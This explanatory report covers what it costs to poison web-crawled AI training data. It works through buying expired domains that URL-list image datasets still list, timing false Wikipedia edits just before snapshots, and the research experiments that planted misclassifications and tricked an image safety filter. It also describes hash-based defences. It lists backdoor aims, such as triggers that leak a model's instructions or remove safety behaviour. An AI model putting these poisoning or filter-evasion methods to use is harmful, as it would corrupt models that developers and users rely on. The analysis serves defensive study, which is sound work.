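# The Economics of Attacking and Defending Web-Crawled Training Data

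## What is a web-crawled training corpus, and where can outsiders change it?

A web-crawled training corpus is a collection of text or images that a program called a crawler has copied from the public web to train an AI model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on so much text that most of it usually comes from the open web. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A recent corpus contains several trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. The developer does not know the people who wrote the pages or the people who can change them.

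Poisoning means planting material in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. Each planted page, text or image is called a poisoned document. How serious the threat is depends largely on how much money an outsider must spend to get poisoned documents into a corpus and how much a developer must spend to keep them out.

### From web page to model

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that publishes a new copy of a large part of the web about once a month. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest copy contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, fetched between 6 and 19 November. About 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl's *About* page cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019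 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

A web page enters Common Crawl's archive only if the crawler finds it and then selects it. The crawler finds pages through links from other pages or through sitemaps, which are lists of addresses that sites publish for crawlers. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in *Mixture of questions* (2023), a thread on the organisation's mailing list, that a domain's rank in the web's network of links determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. A site's owner can turn the crawler away with a robots.txt file, which holds instructions for crawlers. Even when the owner allows crawling, the crawl generally takes only a subset of the site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

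Three of the organisation's own researchers, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), modelled this selection in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. They describe the crawl as a persistent core of well-linked material, which the crawler captures every time, surrounded by a shell that it captures only sometimes. They point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. An attacker's text must also be on a page the crawler fetches. A new site with no links pointing to it presumably starts in the shell or outside the crawl altogether, whereas a comment on an established site benefits from that site's rank.

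Dolma 3, the corpus that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models, is the easiest example for following what happens after the crawl, because *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a count at nearly every step. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, none later than December 2024. A text extractor removed each page's code, menus and layout. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, so its copy lacks text that scripts load later, such as most advertising, but usually includes readers' comments.

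Rule-based filters then removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and documents with too many symbols, too much internal repetition or common spam phrases. A language filter kept only English documents, and a final set of rules applied to individual sentences. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, removed most of the remainder. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Ai2 kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so a page that someone has slightly altered can replace its own older version. A third pass looked for long passages that recur in many documents and left 9.7 billion documents.

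Ai2 then scored the text with a quality classifier, a small program it had trained to tell chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. It sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, left out weak material and repeated the best up to seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 in the original collection. The 104 crawls held many copies of the same pages, so that ratio is not our recipe's chance of reaching the final mix.

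Training on this mix is called pretraining, the first and largest stage. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the resulting model into an assistant or agent. Between the two, Ai2 added a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. More than a fifth of these came from Common Crawl pages that the classifier scored highly, so such a page may be used in both pretraining and this stage.

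None of these steps is designed to detect poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that the usual filters are designed to remove poor or unnatural text and that they assess whole documents. They are therefore unlikely to remove a fluent but false comment under a decent recipe.

The finished corpus is mostly web text, as the counts in *Olmo 3* show:

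| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of mix, by tokens | Documents in mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 3.15 billion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 83.8 million |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 526 million |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 95.5 million |
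| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 9.10 million |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 4.24 million |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 3.87 billion |

Ai2 publishes the larger collection separately, as the *Dolma 3 Pool*, and percentages differ between the pool and the mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the mix by tokens, about 0.11% of the mix by documents, and 0.067% of the pool by documents. A poison rate, the share of a corpus that is poisoned, is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it counts tokens or documents. A one-line malicious comment on a long page makes the whole page a poisoned document but adds very few poisoned tokens.

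Dolma 3 is still in use. *SwaFlow* (November 2026), a study of a different type of language model, trains on it and counts 6.35 trillion tokens with another tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Ai2's release marks repeated passages for removal, but the study did not remove them. These passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of their bytes. The omission hardly matters for the study's purposes, but it shows that a model can be trained on a less thoroughly cleaned version of a published corpus than the corpus's makers intended.

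### Who controls the content, and until when

Outsiders can affect the training data by changing a page only until the last copy used for training is made. When that happens depends on the kind of dataset.

Many image collections are URL-list datasets, which means their makers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the pictures. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for publishing only a list. The makers fix the addresses and captions but not the pictures, so whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user receives, perhaps years after anyone inspected it. Two users can therefore end up with different data under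 the same dataset name. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this split-view poisoning, and the cheapest way to carry one out is to buy domains whose owners have let them lapse.

A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, made at one time and then distributed to everyone. Common Crawl's raw archives, which the organisation describes as "immutable once written", are snapshots, and so are the copies of Wikipedia that the encyclopedia releases. Nobody can change a snapshot after it is made, so an outsider has to change the source beforehand. If a volunteer undoes a false edit an hour after the snapshot, the snapshot keeps the false version. An attacker who can predict the time of the snapshot can therefore make a false edit just before it, which is called frontrunning poisoning. Old snapshots also stay in use for a long time. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, although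 the Olmo 3 paper appeared in December 2025, so that part of the corpus contains none of the edits, good or bad, made in between.

Developers also run their own crawlers. Ai2 collected 238 million PDFs for Dolma 3 with AI2Bot. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather material for its foundation models, the general-purpose models beneath its products. Anthropic (2026) reports in a summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5 that its crawler collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 lists deduplication and classification among the company's cleaning methods. The site's owner controls a page until the crawler fetches it, and the developer controls everything after that, including whether to fetch the page again. Neither attackers nor independent researchers can download the result to see whether a planted page got in, so nearly all measurements of what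 survives come from open corpora. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the major laboratories' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering.

### The attacker and the attacker's aims

The attacker in this literature works from outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues assume a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" who can alter the content at a small number of a dataset's addresses and knows only the published list of them. This person cannot add addresses or rewrite captions, and gets no help from the people who maintain or download the data. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who knows even less. This attacker uses the web as any visitor or publisher would, cannot tell which pages a crawler will take, and never sees the developer's code, data or model. The attacker's one advantage is being able to test a text beforehand against the filtering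 tools that open projects release.

The two assumptions lead to different kinds of attack. An attacker who controls an address on a published list can be sure that every later download from it will contain the poisoned data, as long as users do not check the files against the originals. Leaving comments across the web offers no such certainty, so what matters there is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempt to plant a document ends with that document in the final corpus.

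As for what the attacker wants, four aims recur:

- A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, the trigger. One version makes the model repeat the instructions it has been given, which may be confidential, whenever the trigger turns up.
- Other attackers would promote a false or partisan claim to everyone who asks about the subject. Graf and colleagues test this with commercial rivals, planting text that favours Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Defamation of a public figure works in the same way.
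- General damage makes the model worse or less trusted. The planted text might teach it to answer questions on some topic with gibberish, or to give the wrong company as its maker.
- Removal of safety behaviour leads the model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

These aims overlap, since an attacker can make the gibberish or the harmful compliance appear only in response to a trigger, but the aim still affects the cost of an attack. A trigger has to survive processing letter for letter, while a false claim can be reworded as long as its meaning is kept. When Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, as some developers do to improve web text, most of the false claims survived but few of the triggers did. However, a false claim must compete with whatever the rest of the corpus says about the same subject, and a trigger that occurs nowhere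 else has no such competition.

### Counting the cost

Most planted pages never reach a model, so the cost of planting one page is nearly always the wrong price to quote for an attack. The cost per poisoned document that reaches training is a better measure because it includes the money spent on pages that failed.

Graf and colleagues supply the first half of the calculation: an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus, with an inclusion probability of *p*, must make *n*/*p* attempts. Now add money. Suppose that each attempt costs *c*, and that the attacker also has a fixed cost *F*, which does not depend on the number of attempts. The total is *F* + *c* × *n*/*p*, and dividing by *n* gives

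cost per poisoned document that reaches training = *F*/*n* + *c*/*p*

The fixed part, such as the cost of writing the software that posts the comments or registering a domain, shrinks per item as the campaign grows. A domain costs the same whether a dataset lists one picture on it or ten thousand, so the cost per picture can fall almost to nothing. The second part, the cost of writing and posting each text, does not shrink with scale, and a low inclusion probability multiplies it.

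Suppose a comment costs one cent to write and post, and the software to do it costs $100. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment has about a 0.13% chance of being included in the corpus, so each included comment takes about 770 attempts, which cost $7.70. If the attacker wants 100 included comments, the software adds $1 to the cost of each, bringing it to $8.70 rather than one cent.

The $7.70 figure is too high, however, because the 0.13% refers to pages drawn at random from a crawl, and only 3.4% of those had comments. An attacker would pay to post only on pages that accept comments. Counting only pages with comments, the estimates imply an inclusion probability of about 4%, or 25 comments per surviving document, which lowers the cost of posting to 25 cents. Since the same experiment produces both percentages, an inclusion probability is hard to interpret without knowing what counted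 as an attempt, and a price per attempt has to use the same definition. Another error makes the cost estimates too low. The sample consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so neither percentage allows for the chance that the crawler fails to return after the comment is posted.

The model may train seven times on a surviving document in a high quality tier, and only once on another. A poisoned document that reaches the corpus may still have no effect on the model. The effect depends on how many poisoned documents get in and on how much of their influence remains after later training.

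Like the attacker, the developer has a fixed cost and a cost per document, but the number of documents is different. The fixed cost is designing a filter, and the cost per document is running it. Because the developer does not know which documents are poisoned, it has to run the filter on the whole collection, which for Dolma 3 held 252.6 billion documents.

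## What does it cost to buy pages that a dataset already lists?

Domain names are leased, and the holder pays a fee for each year of registration. If the holder stops paying, perhaps because the company has failed or a renewal reminder went to an unused mailbox, the registration eventually lapses and anyone may register the name. The new holder controls every address under that name, including those that a URL-list dataset still gives for the old site's pictures, and can serve any picture to anyone who downloads from them.

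Buying lapsed domains is the cheapest form of split-view poisoning. In the formula for the cost per poisoned document, the price of the domain is the fixed cost *F*. The cost per attempt *c* is close to zero, because one picture can replace thousands, and the inclusion probability *p* is close to one for any user who downloads the whole list and does not check the files. The cost per poisoned document therefore depends mainly on how many listed pictures are on lapsed domains.

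This method mostly does not work on text corpora, because the buyer of an old domain can change what later crawls find there but not Common Crawl's existing archives. The purchase may still help, since an old domain keeps the links that point to it, which is also why spammers buy such domains. But the buyer cannot be sure that the crawler will visit or that the pages will pass the filters.

### How much was for sale

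Carlini and colleagues checked ten URL-list datasets for expired domains that an attacker could buy. Three are older collections of face pictures labelled with names, mostly of celebrities. The other seven pair pictures from the web with captions that a program took from the surrounding page. The researchers looked up every domain from two distant data centres, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no such name. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells registrations, was itself offering it in August. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

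They then took prices from Google Domains, ranked the domains by listed pictures per dollar, and worked down the ranking until the budget ran out. At least 0.01% of each dataset was available for less than $60 a year. The paper's first version, from 2023, gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $10,000, and Fast Company Middle East's *You can poison AI datasets for just $60, a new study shows* repeats those figures. The revised version, which Carlini and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, uses a budget of $1,000 but keeps the old range in its text, so a reader can easily mistake that range for what $1,000 buys. The correct share for $1,000 must lie between the shares for $60 and $10,000. All these shares are minimums, since the researchers looked up prices for only the 10,000 most useful domains in each dataset.

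The best bargains run out quickly. In the least exposed dataset, the first $60 bought about half of what $10,000 did.

Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new lists are not safe either. COYO-700M, a list of roughly 700 million captioned pictures, came out on 30 August 2022. The researchers checked it the same day and found that 0.15% of its pictures were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for $10,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, and some of the first sites they visited had disappeared by the time they published it.

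Exposure matters only if people still download the listed pictures. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, the three with the most pictures and three chosen at random, and recorded requests for six months from August 2022. They received about 15 million a month, many from ordinary crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's URLs on their domains, including at least one on each of the six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of 3.3 million pictures, only 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that visited each month met these criteria. Across the ten datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so nobody received a false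 picture.

Even the least popular datasets had at least three downloads a month. At that rate, a $60 lease would reach 36 copies of the dataset in a year, at about $1.67 per copy. People who downloaded the listed files before the domain changed hands and kept them are not affected.

Users rarely downloaded the largest lists whole. These lists more often served as sources for smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of addresses from one part of LAION-5B. A purchased domain may therefore supply pictures to several datasets at once. If the makers of the smaller list chose pictures by scores computed on the originals, a replacement picture is still listed under the original's score.

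### The price of one picture

LAION-400M lists about 408 million pictures, so an attacker who spends $60 to control 0.01% of them gets about 40,800, at roughly $0.0015 each. For COYO-700M, the first 70,000 pictures cost about $0.0009 each. Spending $10,000 to control 0.15% of that list raises the average to just under one cent. These prices are calculated from the paper's figures at August 2022 prices and cover only the domains.

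These prices are also for pictures that the attacker did not choose. The attacker cannot change the captions, and a model of this kind learns by matching pictures to captions, so someone who wants a model to mistake a certain photograph for an apple needs listed pictures whose captions already mention apples. If a domain costs $10 and the dataset lists 5,000 pictures on it, each picture costs 0.2 cents. But if only 50 of the captions mention apples, each useful picture costs 20 cents.

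Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of targeting on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing only pictures on domains that an attacker could have bought. In one experiment, they picked ten everyday categories, such as "apple", and an unrelated photograph for each. For each category, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the category's name with the unrelated photograph. They then trained a CLIP-style model, which learns to judge how well a picture fits a piece of text. The model assigned the photograph to the wrong category in 60% of cases.

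The second experiment attacked a filter that uses the same sort of model to block sexual images in Stable Diffusion, a popular picture generator. The researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's labels marked as unsafe. According to the main text, the filter then blocked the harmless pictures in more than 90% of cases. The appendix gives 90%, which would be nine of the ten.

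Each target took 1,000 pictures, about 0.00025% of the dataset. According to the appendix, the $1,000 limit covered the domains for all ten targets of an experiment together, about 10,000 pictures. The price was therefore at most 10 cents per picture and $100 per target. Counting only the targets that worked, it was at most $167 for a misclassified photograph and $111 for a wrongly blocked one. The 10-cent maximum is nearly 70 times the price per picture of buying without regard to captions.

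The $100 figure applies to categories the researchers chose because cheap domains for sale had at least 1,000 suitable captions. An attacker targeting a particular politician or product is limited to the captions on lapsed domains, and for a rare name there may not be enough of them at any price. However, each target here needed only 1,000 well-chosen pictures, about one-fortieth of the paper's well-known 0.01%.

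### What expired domains cost in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since 2022, but its prices are easy to update. VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, charges registrars a fixed wholesale fee for each name. Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026) reported in April that the fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026, and that VeriSign's contract would let it reach $13.42 by the end of the current term. A $0.20 fee to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, brings a registrar's minimum cost to $11.17, according to *.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026). Retail prices also include the registrar's markup. A lapsed .com name that nobody else wants costs the same as a new one, so $60 still buys perhaps four or five.

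Names that somebody else does want sell on a resale market where prices vary widely. Dynadot's *Q2 2026 Domain Intelligence Report* (2026) covers more than 54,000 sales on the registrar's own marketplace between April and June 2026. The median price was $18.87, and 88.9% of the sales closed below $50. Prices are much higher on Sedo, where most names sell at a fixed asking price. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported in March that the median price for a .com name there was $595. The *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026) from SIDN, the Dutch .nl registry, gives a typical price of about €500 for a .nl name on Sedo.

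These prices depend mostly on the name itself. Short names without hyphens sell for the most. On Dynadot's marketplace, the median price of a domain with 10,000 links pointing to it was only 5% higher than that of a domain with 50. Age made almost no difference between one year and twenty. If buyers pay so little extra for links, they probably pay nothing extra for the number of pictures an old dataset lists under a domain, and that number is the only thing a poisoner needs.

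Resellers still compete heavily for lapsed domains. The security company Infoblox counted about 50,400 re-registered each day in the first half of 2026, excluding country endings such as .de. That was nearly a fifth of all new registrations under the remaining endings. Drop-catching services race to register a name the moment the registry releases it. *Game of Registrars*, by Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, describes how some registrars sell their customers' expired names before release, so those names never become available to drop-catching services. A reseller who knows that someone wants a particular name can charge a high price. When Infoblox let one of its own domains lapse by mistake, the new owner asked $40,000 to return it.

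Most lapsed names attract no such interest. *Panning for gold.com* (Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, 2018) followed 28 million expiring domains for nine months of 2017 and found that new registrants took only about 10% of them, mostly on the day of release. The names registered quickly were older and shorter, and they were more than three times as likely to have a record in the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. A site with thousands of pictures in a dataset once had real content, so its domain is presumably more sought after than average.

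The 2022 survey had already allowed for that competition. It counted only names that had been without an owner since at least May and that a registrar was still offering in August, so the drop-catchers had passed them over. Suppose resellers had since taken every one, and the 40,800 LAION-400M pictures were spread over five domains. The five would cost $94 at Dynadot's median price, or 0.23 cents per picture, and $2,975 at Sedo's, or about 7 cents per picture. Sedo's price is about 50 times the original price, but still a small sum for an attacker with a serious purpose.

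### Is it worth the work?

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that an attacker's effort would probably outweigh the benefit, whatever the domains cost. The attacker has to find the right expired addresses, buy the domains and prepare material in the right format.

Togelius has a point about the size of the effort, though part of the search is quick. LAION-400M's pictures are spread over 5.6 million domains, and at the limit of 500 lookups a second that Carlini and colleagues set themselves, checking them all once takes about three hours. Comparing prices, matching captions and setting up servers would take a person longer. If we assume that all of it would take a skilled programmer a week at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $4,000, or nearly 70 times the $60 for the domains. Adding the $1,000 limit in the targeted experiments would bring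 the total for ten targets to $5,000, or about $830 for each successful misclassification. That is far more than the headline price, but a small company could still afford it.

Criminals already buy expired domains for profit. Infoblox tracks one group, which it calls Sable Squirrel, that runs illegal sports streams to draw customers to betting sites and buys expired domains at auction for the trust and traffic they bring. Infoblox was able to price about 160 of those purchases, which totaled more than $430,000, or about $2,700 each. It estimates that the group has spent more than $7 million on expired domains overall, assuming the other purchases cost about as much.

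Other buyers have used lapsed domains almost exactly as split-view poisoning requires, by taking over an address that other people's software still calls. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes attackers who registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from it, and the attackers used it to steal card details. According to Infoblox, in February 2026 someone bought the lapsed domain of a marketing service whose addresses were still embedded in the pages of major media sites, and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

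So labour alone does not keep people away. The reward more likely explains the difference. Sable Squirrel puts a typical domain to use within about five days of buying it, and the domain can start bringing in customers at once. A poisoner has to wait until somebody downloads the data, trains a model and gives it to people who matter to the attacker, and may never learn whether any of this happened. Togelius's objection is therefore strongest against an attacker who wants money soon, and much weaker against one who can wait and wants to discredit a model or get a picture past a filter.

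Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already tried such an attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose pictures had also changed. Conceptual Captions gave them the best data because they had its original files. Among domains with more than ten pictures in that dataset, comparing the pictures by appearance turned up one that met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every picture requested. An exact comparison of the files added two more domains, but in both cases the registration had lapsed temporarily and the original owner had re-encoded the pictures.

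For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original release of November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They no longer had the original pictures, so they compared numerical summaries of the pictures' content. By August, the summaries had changed for 183 million pictures, about 45% of the list. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains that hosted these pictures, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

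The search covered two of the ten datasets and ended in 2022, and a careful attacker with a few domains could have escaped it. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, told Fast Company Middle East that poisoning in general "doesn't really seem to have happened, ever", and that the researchers wondered why. Still, the squatter's advertisement shows on a small scale that the mechanism works. Although nobody intended it, everyone who downloaded Conceptual Captions while that server was running received advertisements paired with captions written for other pictures.

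### Checking the files

Cryptographic hashes can fully prevent split-view poisoning. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters that changes if the file changes at all, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the dataset's makers publish each picture's hash beside its address, the user's software can hash what it downloads and discard anything that doesn't match.

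Checking images against hashes costs very little. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of LAION-400M would fit into about 13 gigabytes, and computing them takes little work compared with downloading the images. The dataset's makers must compute the hashes before any attack, because a hash from a later download only matches whatever the server returned that day.

The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data, because honest websites also recompress their pictures, crop them or upload sharper versions, and any such change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of these matched their hashes. Requiring a match would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still online. If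 an attacker had poisoned 0.01% of the pictures still online, or 290, the check would remove all of them, along with about 6,200 other pictures for each one. A newer list would lose fewer pictures, but it would also have fewer lapsed domains for an attacker to buy. Discarding only pictures from domains that have changed owner would waste far fewer.

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks rather than the exact contents of the file, so it stays the same, or nearly so, when a website resizes or recompresses the picture. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this type. They would probably expose the squatter's advertisement, which looks nothing like the original. But an attacker who knows about the check can exploit this tolerance for small changes by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

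The researchers told the makers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested SHA-256 hashes. Six of the ten adopted them:

| Dataset | What it lists | Check at the time of the study | Change after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | Faces with names | Cryptographic hashes, added in version 1.2 | Already had hashes |
| FaceScrub | Faces with names | Cryptographic hashes | Already had hashes |
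| VGG Face | Faces with names | None | None reported |
| Conceptual Captions (3M) | Captioned pictures | None | SHA-256 hashes |
| Conceptual 12M | Captioned pictures | None | SHA-256 hashes |
| LAION-400M | Captioned pictures | None | SHA-256 hashes, optional to use |
| LAION-5B (three datasets: English, other languages, no clear language) | Captioned pictures | Hash of the address and caption only | SHA-256 hashes |
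| COYO-700M | Captioned pictures | Perceptual hash | None reported |

Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub have always included hashes, but neither came with an official download program, and of the six most popular unofficial ones the researchers examined for each dataset, only one could verify the files. Checking is easier to introduce for the larger datasets, because about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from a single program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 hashes during the download, but users still have to switch it on and accept the loss of files that fail the check. The researchers write that LAION-400M's makers left the check optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

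The committee that accepted the paper for the 2024 symposium complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no fundamental flaw. The authors replied that the same is true of SQL injection and memory corruption, two familiar software attacks that remain a danger because people do not always use the known defences. Dataset makers' behaviour supports this reply, since the first version of the paper described both the attack and the remedy in 2023, and the authors counted three new datasets released after that without hashes.

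## What does it cost to get a false edit into a Wikipedia snapshot?

A hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. If the page was already false by then, the false version passes the check. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this. The attacker only needs a false sentence to be on the page when someone copies it, which doesn't require lasting control of the page.

Wikipedia is the obvious target because anyone can edit it and developers work from copies. Carlini and colleagues explain that Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers regular snapshots, called dumps. Volunteers quickly undo most malicious edits on the live page, but this doesn't change snapshots already taken. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, deletes its snapshots after about six months, according to *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps* (2017),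 a set of files that a research archive still offers. By then, a malicious edit may already be in other people's datasets.

A false edit can stay in training data for years, as Dolma 3 shows. The source list in *SwaFlow* labels Dolma 3's Wikipedia text "dolma1_7_wiki_en", which means that Ai2 reused it from an older corpus, Dolma 1.7. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) records that Ai2's previous models, OLMo 2, were trained on the same text. A false sentence that stayed on Wikipedia for ten minutes in March 2023 could therefore have reached OLMo 2, then Olmo 3, and then the models of an unrelated study in November 2026.

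### Why the copy times were predictable

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. The Foundation published each run's progress live, and the programs kept almost the same pace from one run to the next, so an article copied five hours into one run would be copied about five hours into the next.

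The snapshots did not record the minute each article was copied, so the researchers estimated it from the edits that had made it into a snapshot and those that had just missed it. These estimates were uncertain by 27 minutes on average, and the researchers' predictions for the following snapshot were off by about 30 minutes in most cases. Adding the two, they assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the moment of copying.

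### Too early or too late

An attacker who edits too early gives the volunteers time to revert the edit before the copy. One who edits too late misses the copy altogether. For a single article, the chance of success is

(1 − probability of a reversion before the copy) × (1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0)

and the researchers averaged this over all articles.

The researchers collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how quickly volunteers revert edits. They identified reversions by the standard phrases that editors leave in their comments. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. The researchers then tried different safety margins between the edit and the predicted time of the copy. With the best margin, 6.5% of edits would have ended up in the snapshot.

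That is far below 32% because the calculation assumes the worst case for the attacker wherever the timing is uncertain. Nobody knows the exact minute of the copy, so an edit counts as too late if it comes after the earliest possible minute, while volunteers have until the latest possible minute to revert an edit.

Carlini and colleagues considered a live test unethical, so they made no edits to Wikipedia. The 6.5% comes from other people's edits and reversions and is not an observed success rate.

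Some factors the estimate leaves out would lower it. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the IP addresses of persistent vandals. The researchers also chose the best margin with hindsight, though they think an attacker could come close to it using older snapshots. Finally, the attack works only if a developer uses the poisoned snapshot. A false edit captured in the February 2023 snapshot but not in March's would have missed Dolma 3.

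Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. It allows only one attempt per article, but a determined attacker could restore the false text after each reversion. The data include only edits that volunteers reverted, so the calculation assumes that they eventually catch every false edit, though they may never notice a plausible wrong date. Finally, the researchers measured the time to each reversion from the edit just before it, which makes the reversion look faster than it was if the volunteer was undoing an older edit.

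The 6.5% figure is probably much too high for someone who wants to alter a hundred thousand articles, because limits and bans matter most in a large campaign. It may well be too low for someone who wants to alter only five, since repeated attempts are most practical at that scale.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 had a higher attack success rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the copy times easier to predict. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may understate the danger, because rare edits make the copy times harder to estimate and the calculation again treats that uncertainty as lowering the attacker's chances. Non-English corpora also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than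 English ones do.

### What share of a corpus is that?

Multiplying the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of a corpus gives a poison rate, but the published figures are inconsistent. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Souly, Rando and colleagues write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of the earlier Dolma. Both can be right only if Wikipedia's share shrank more than sixtyfold between the two corpora.

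*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) derives its figure of 0.27% by taking Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the training corpus, Dolma. That share is about 35 times too high. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the corpus as three trillion tokens, and the Wikipedia text that Ai2 took from it contains 3.7 billion, or about 0.12%. The 4.3% may be a count in billions of tokens mistaken for a percentage, since the Wikipedia part contains roughly four billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer. With the correct share, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.008% of Dolma.

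The error affects an argument in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which uses the 0.27% figure to show that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a corpus, the rate in its main experiments. An attacker could not reach 0.1% of Dolma through Wikipedia alone, but could still exceed the 0.001% that was enough in the same study to make a model produce gibberish on cue.

Developers can also give Wikipedia more weight than its size alone would give it. Soldaini and colleagues describe giving reference works extra weight as common practice, and tested a mix that doubled Wikipedia. For OLMo 2, Ai2 added the extra weight in mid-training, the short stage that follows pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, reproduces the proportions. Wikipedia supplied 7.11% of the smallest of three mid-training samples and 4.86%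 of the largest, which repeated the Wikipedia text four times. The models had already been trained on the same text in pretraining. In the main Dolma 3 mix, by contrast, Ai2 left out about a third of the Wikipedia documents.

| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | Counted by | Poison rate if 6.5% of articles were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text of BERT, an early language model | over 75% | words | about 4.9% |
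| Dolma | 0.12% | tokens | 0.008% |
| Dolma 3, full pool | 0.067% | documents | 0.004% |
| Dolma 3, training mix | 0.11% | documents | 0.007% |
| Dolma 3, training mix | 0.04% | tokens | 0.003% |
| OLMo 2 mid-training, smallest sample | 7.11% | tokens | 0.46% |
| OLMo 2 mid-training, largest sample | 4.86% | tokens | 0.32% |

The word and token rates count every word of a poisoned article as poison. The average Wikipedia document in the Dolma 3 mix is about 590 tokens long, so if the false text in each article were a single 60-token sentence, the true token rates would be about a tenth of those in the table.

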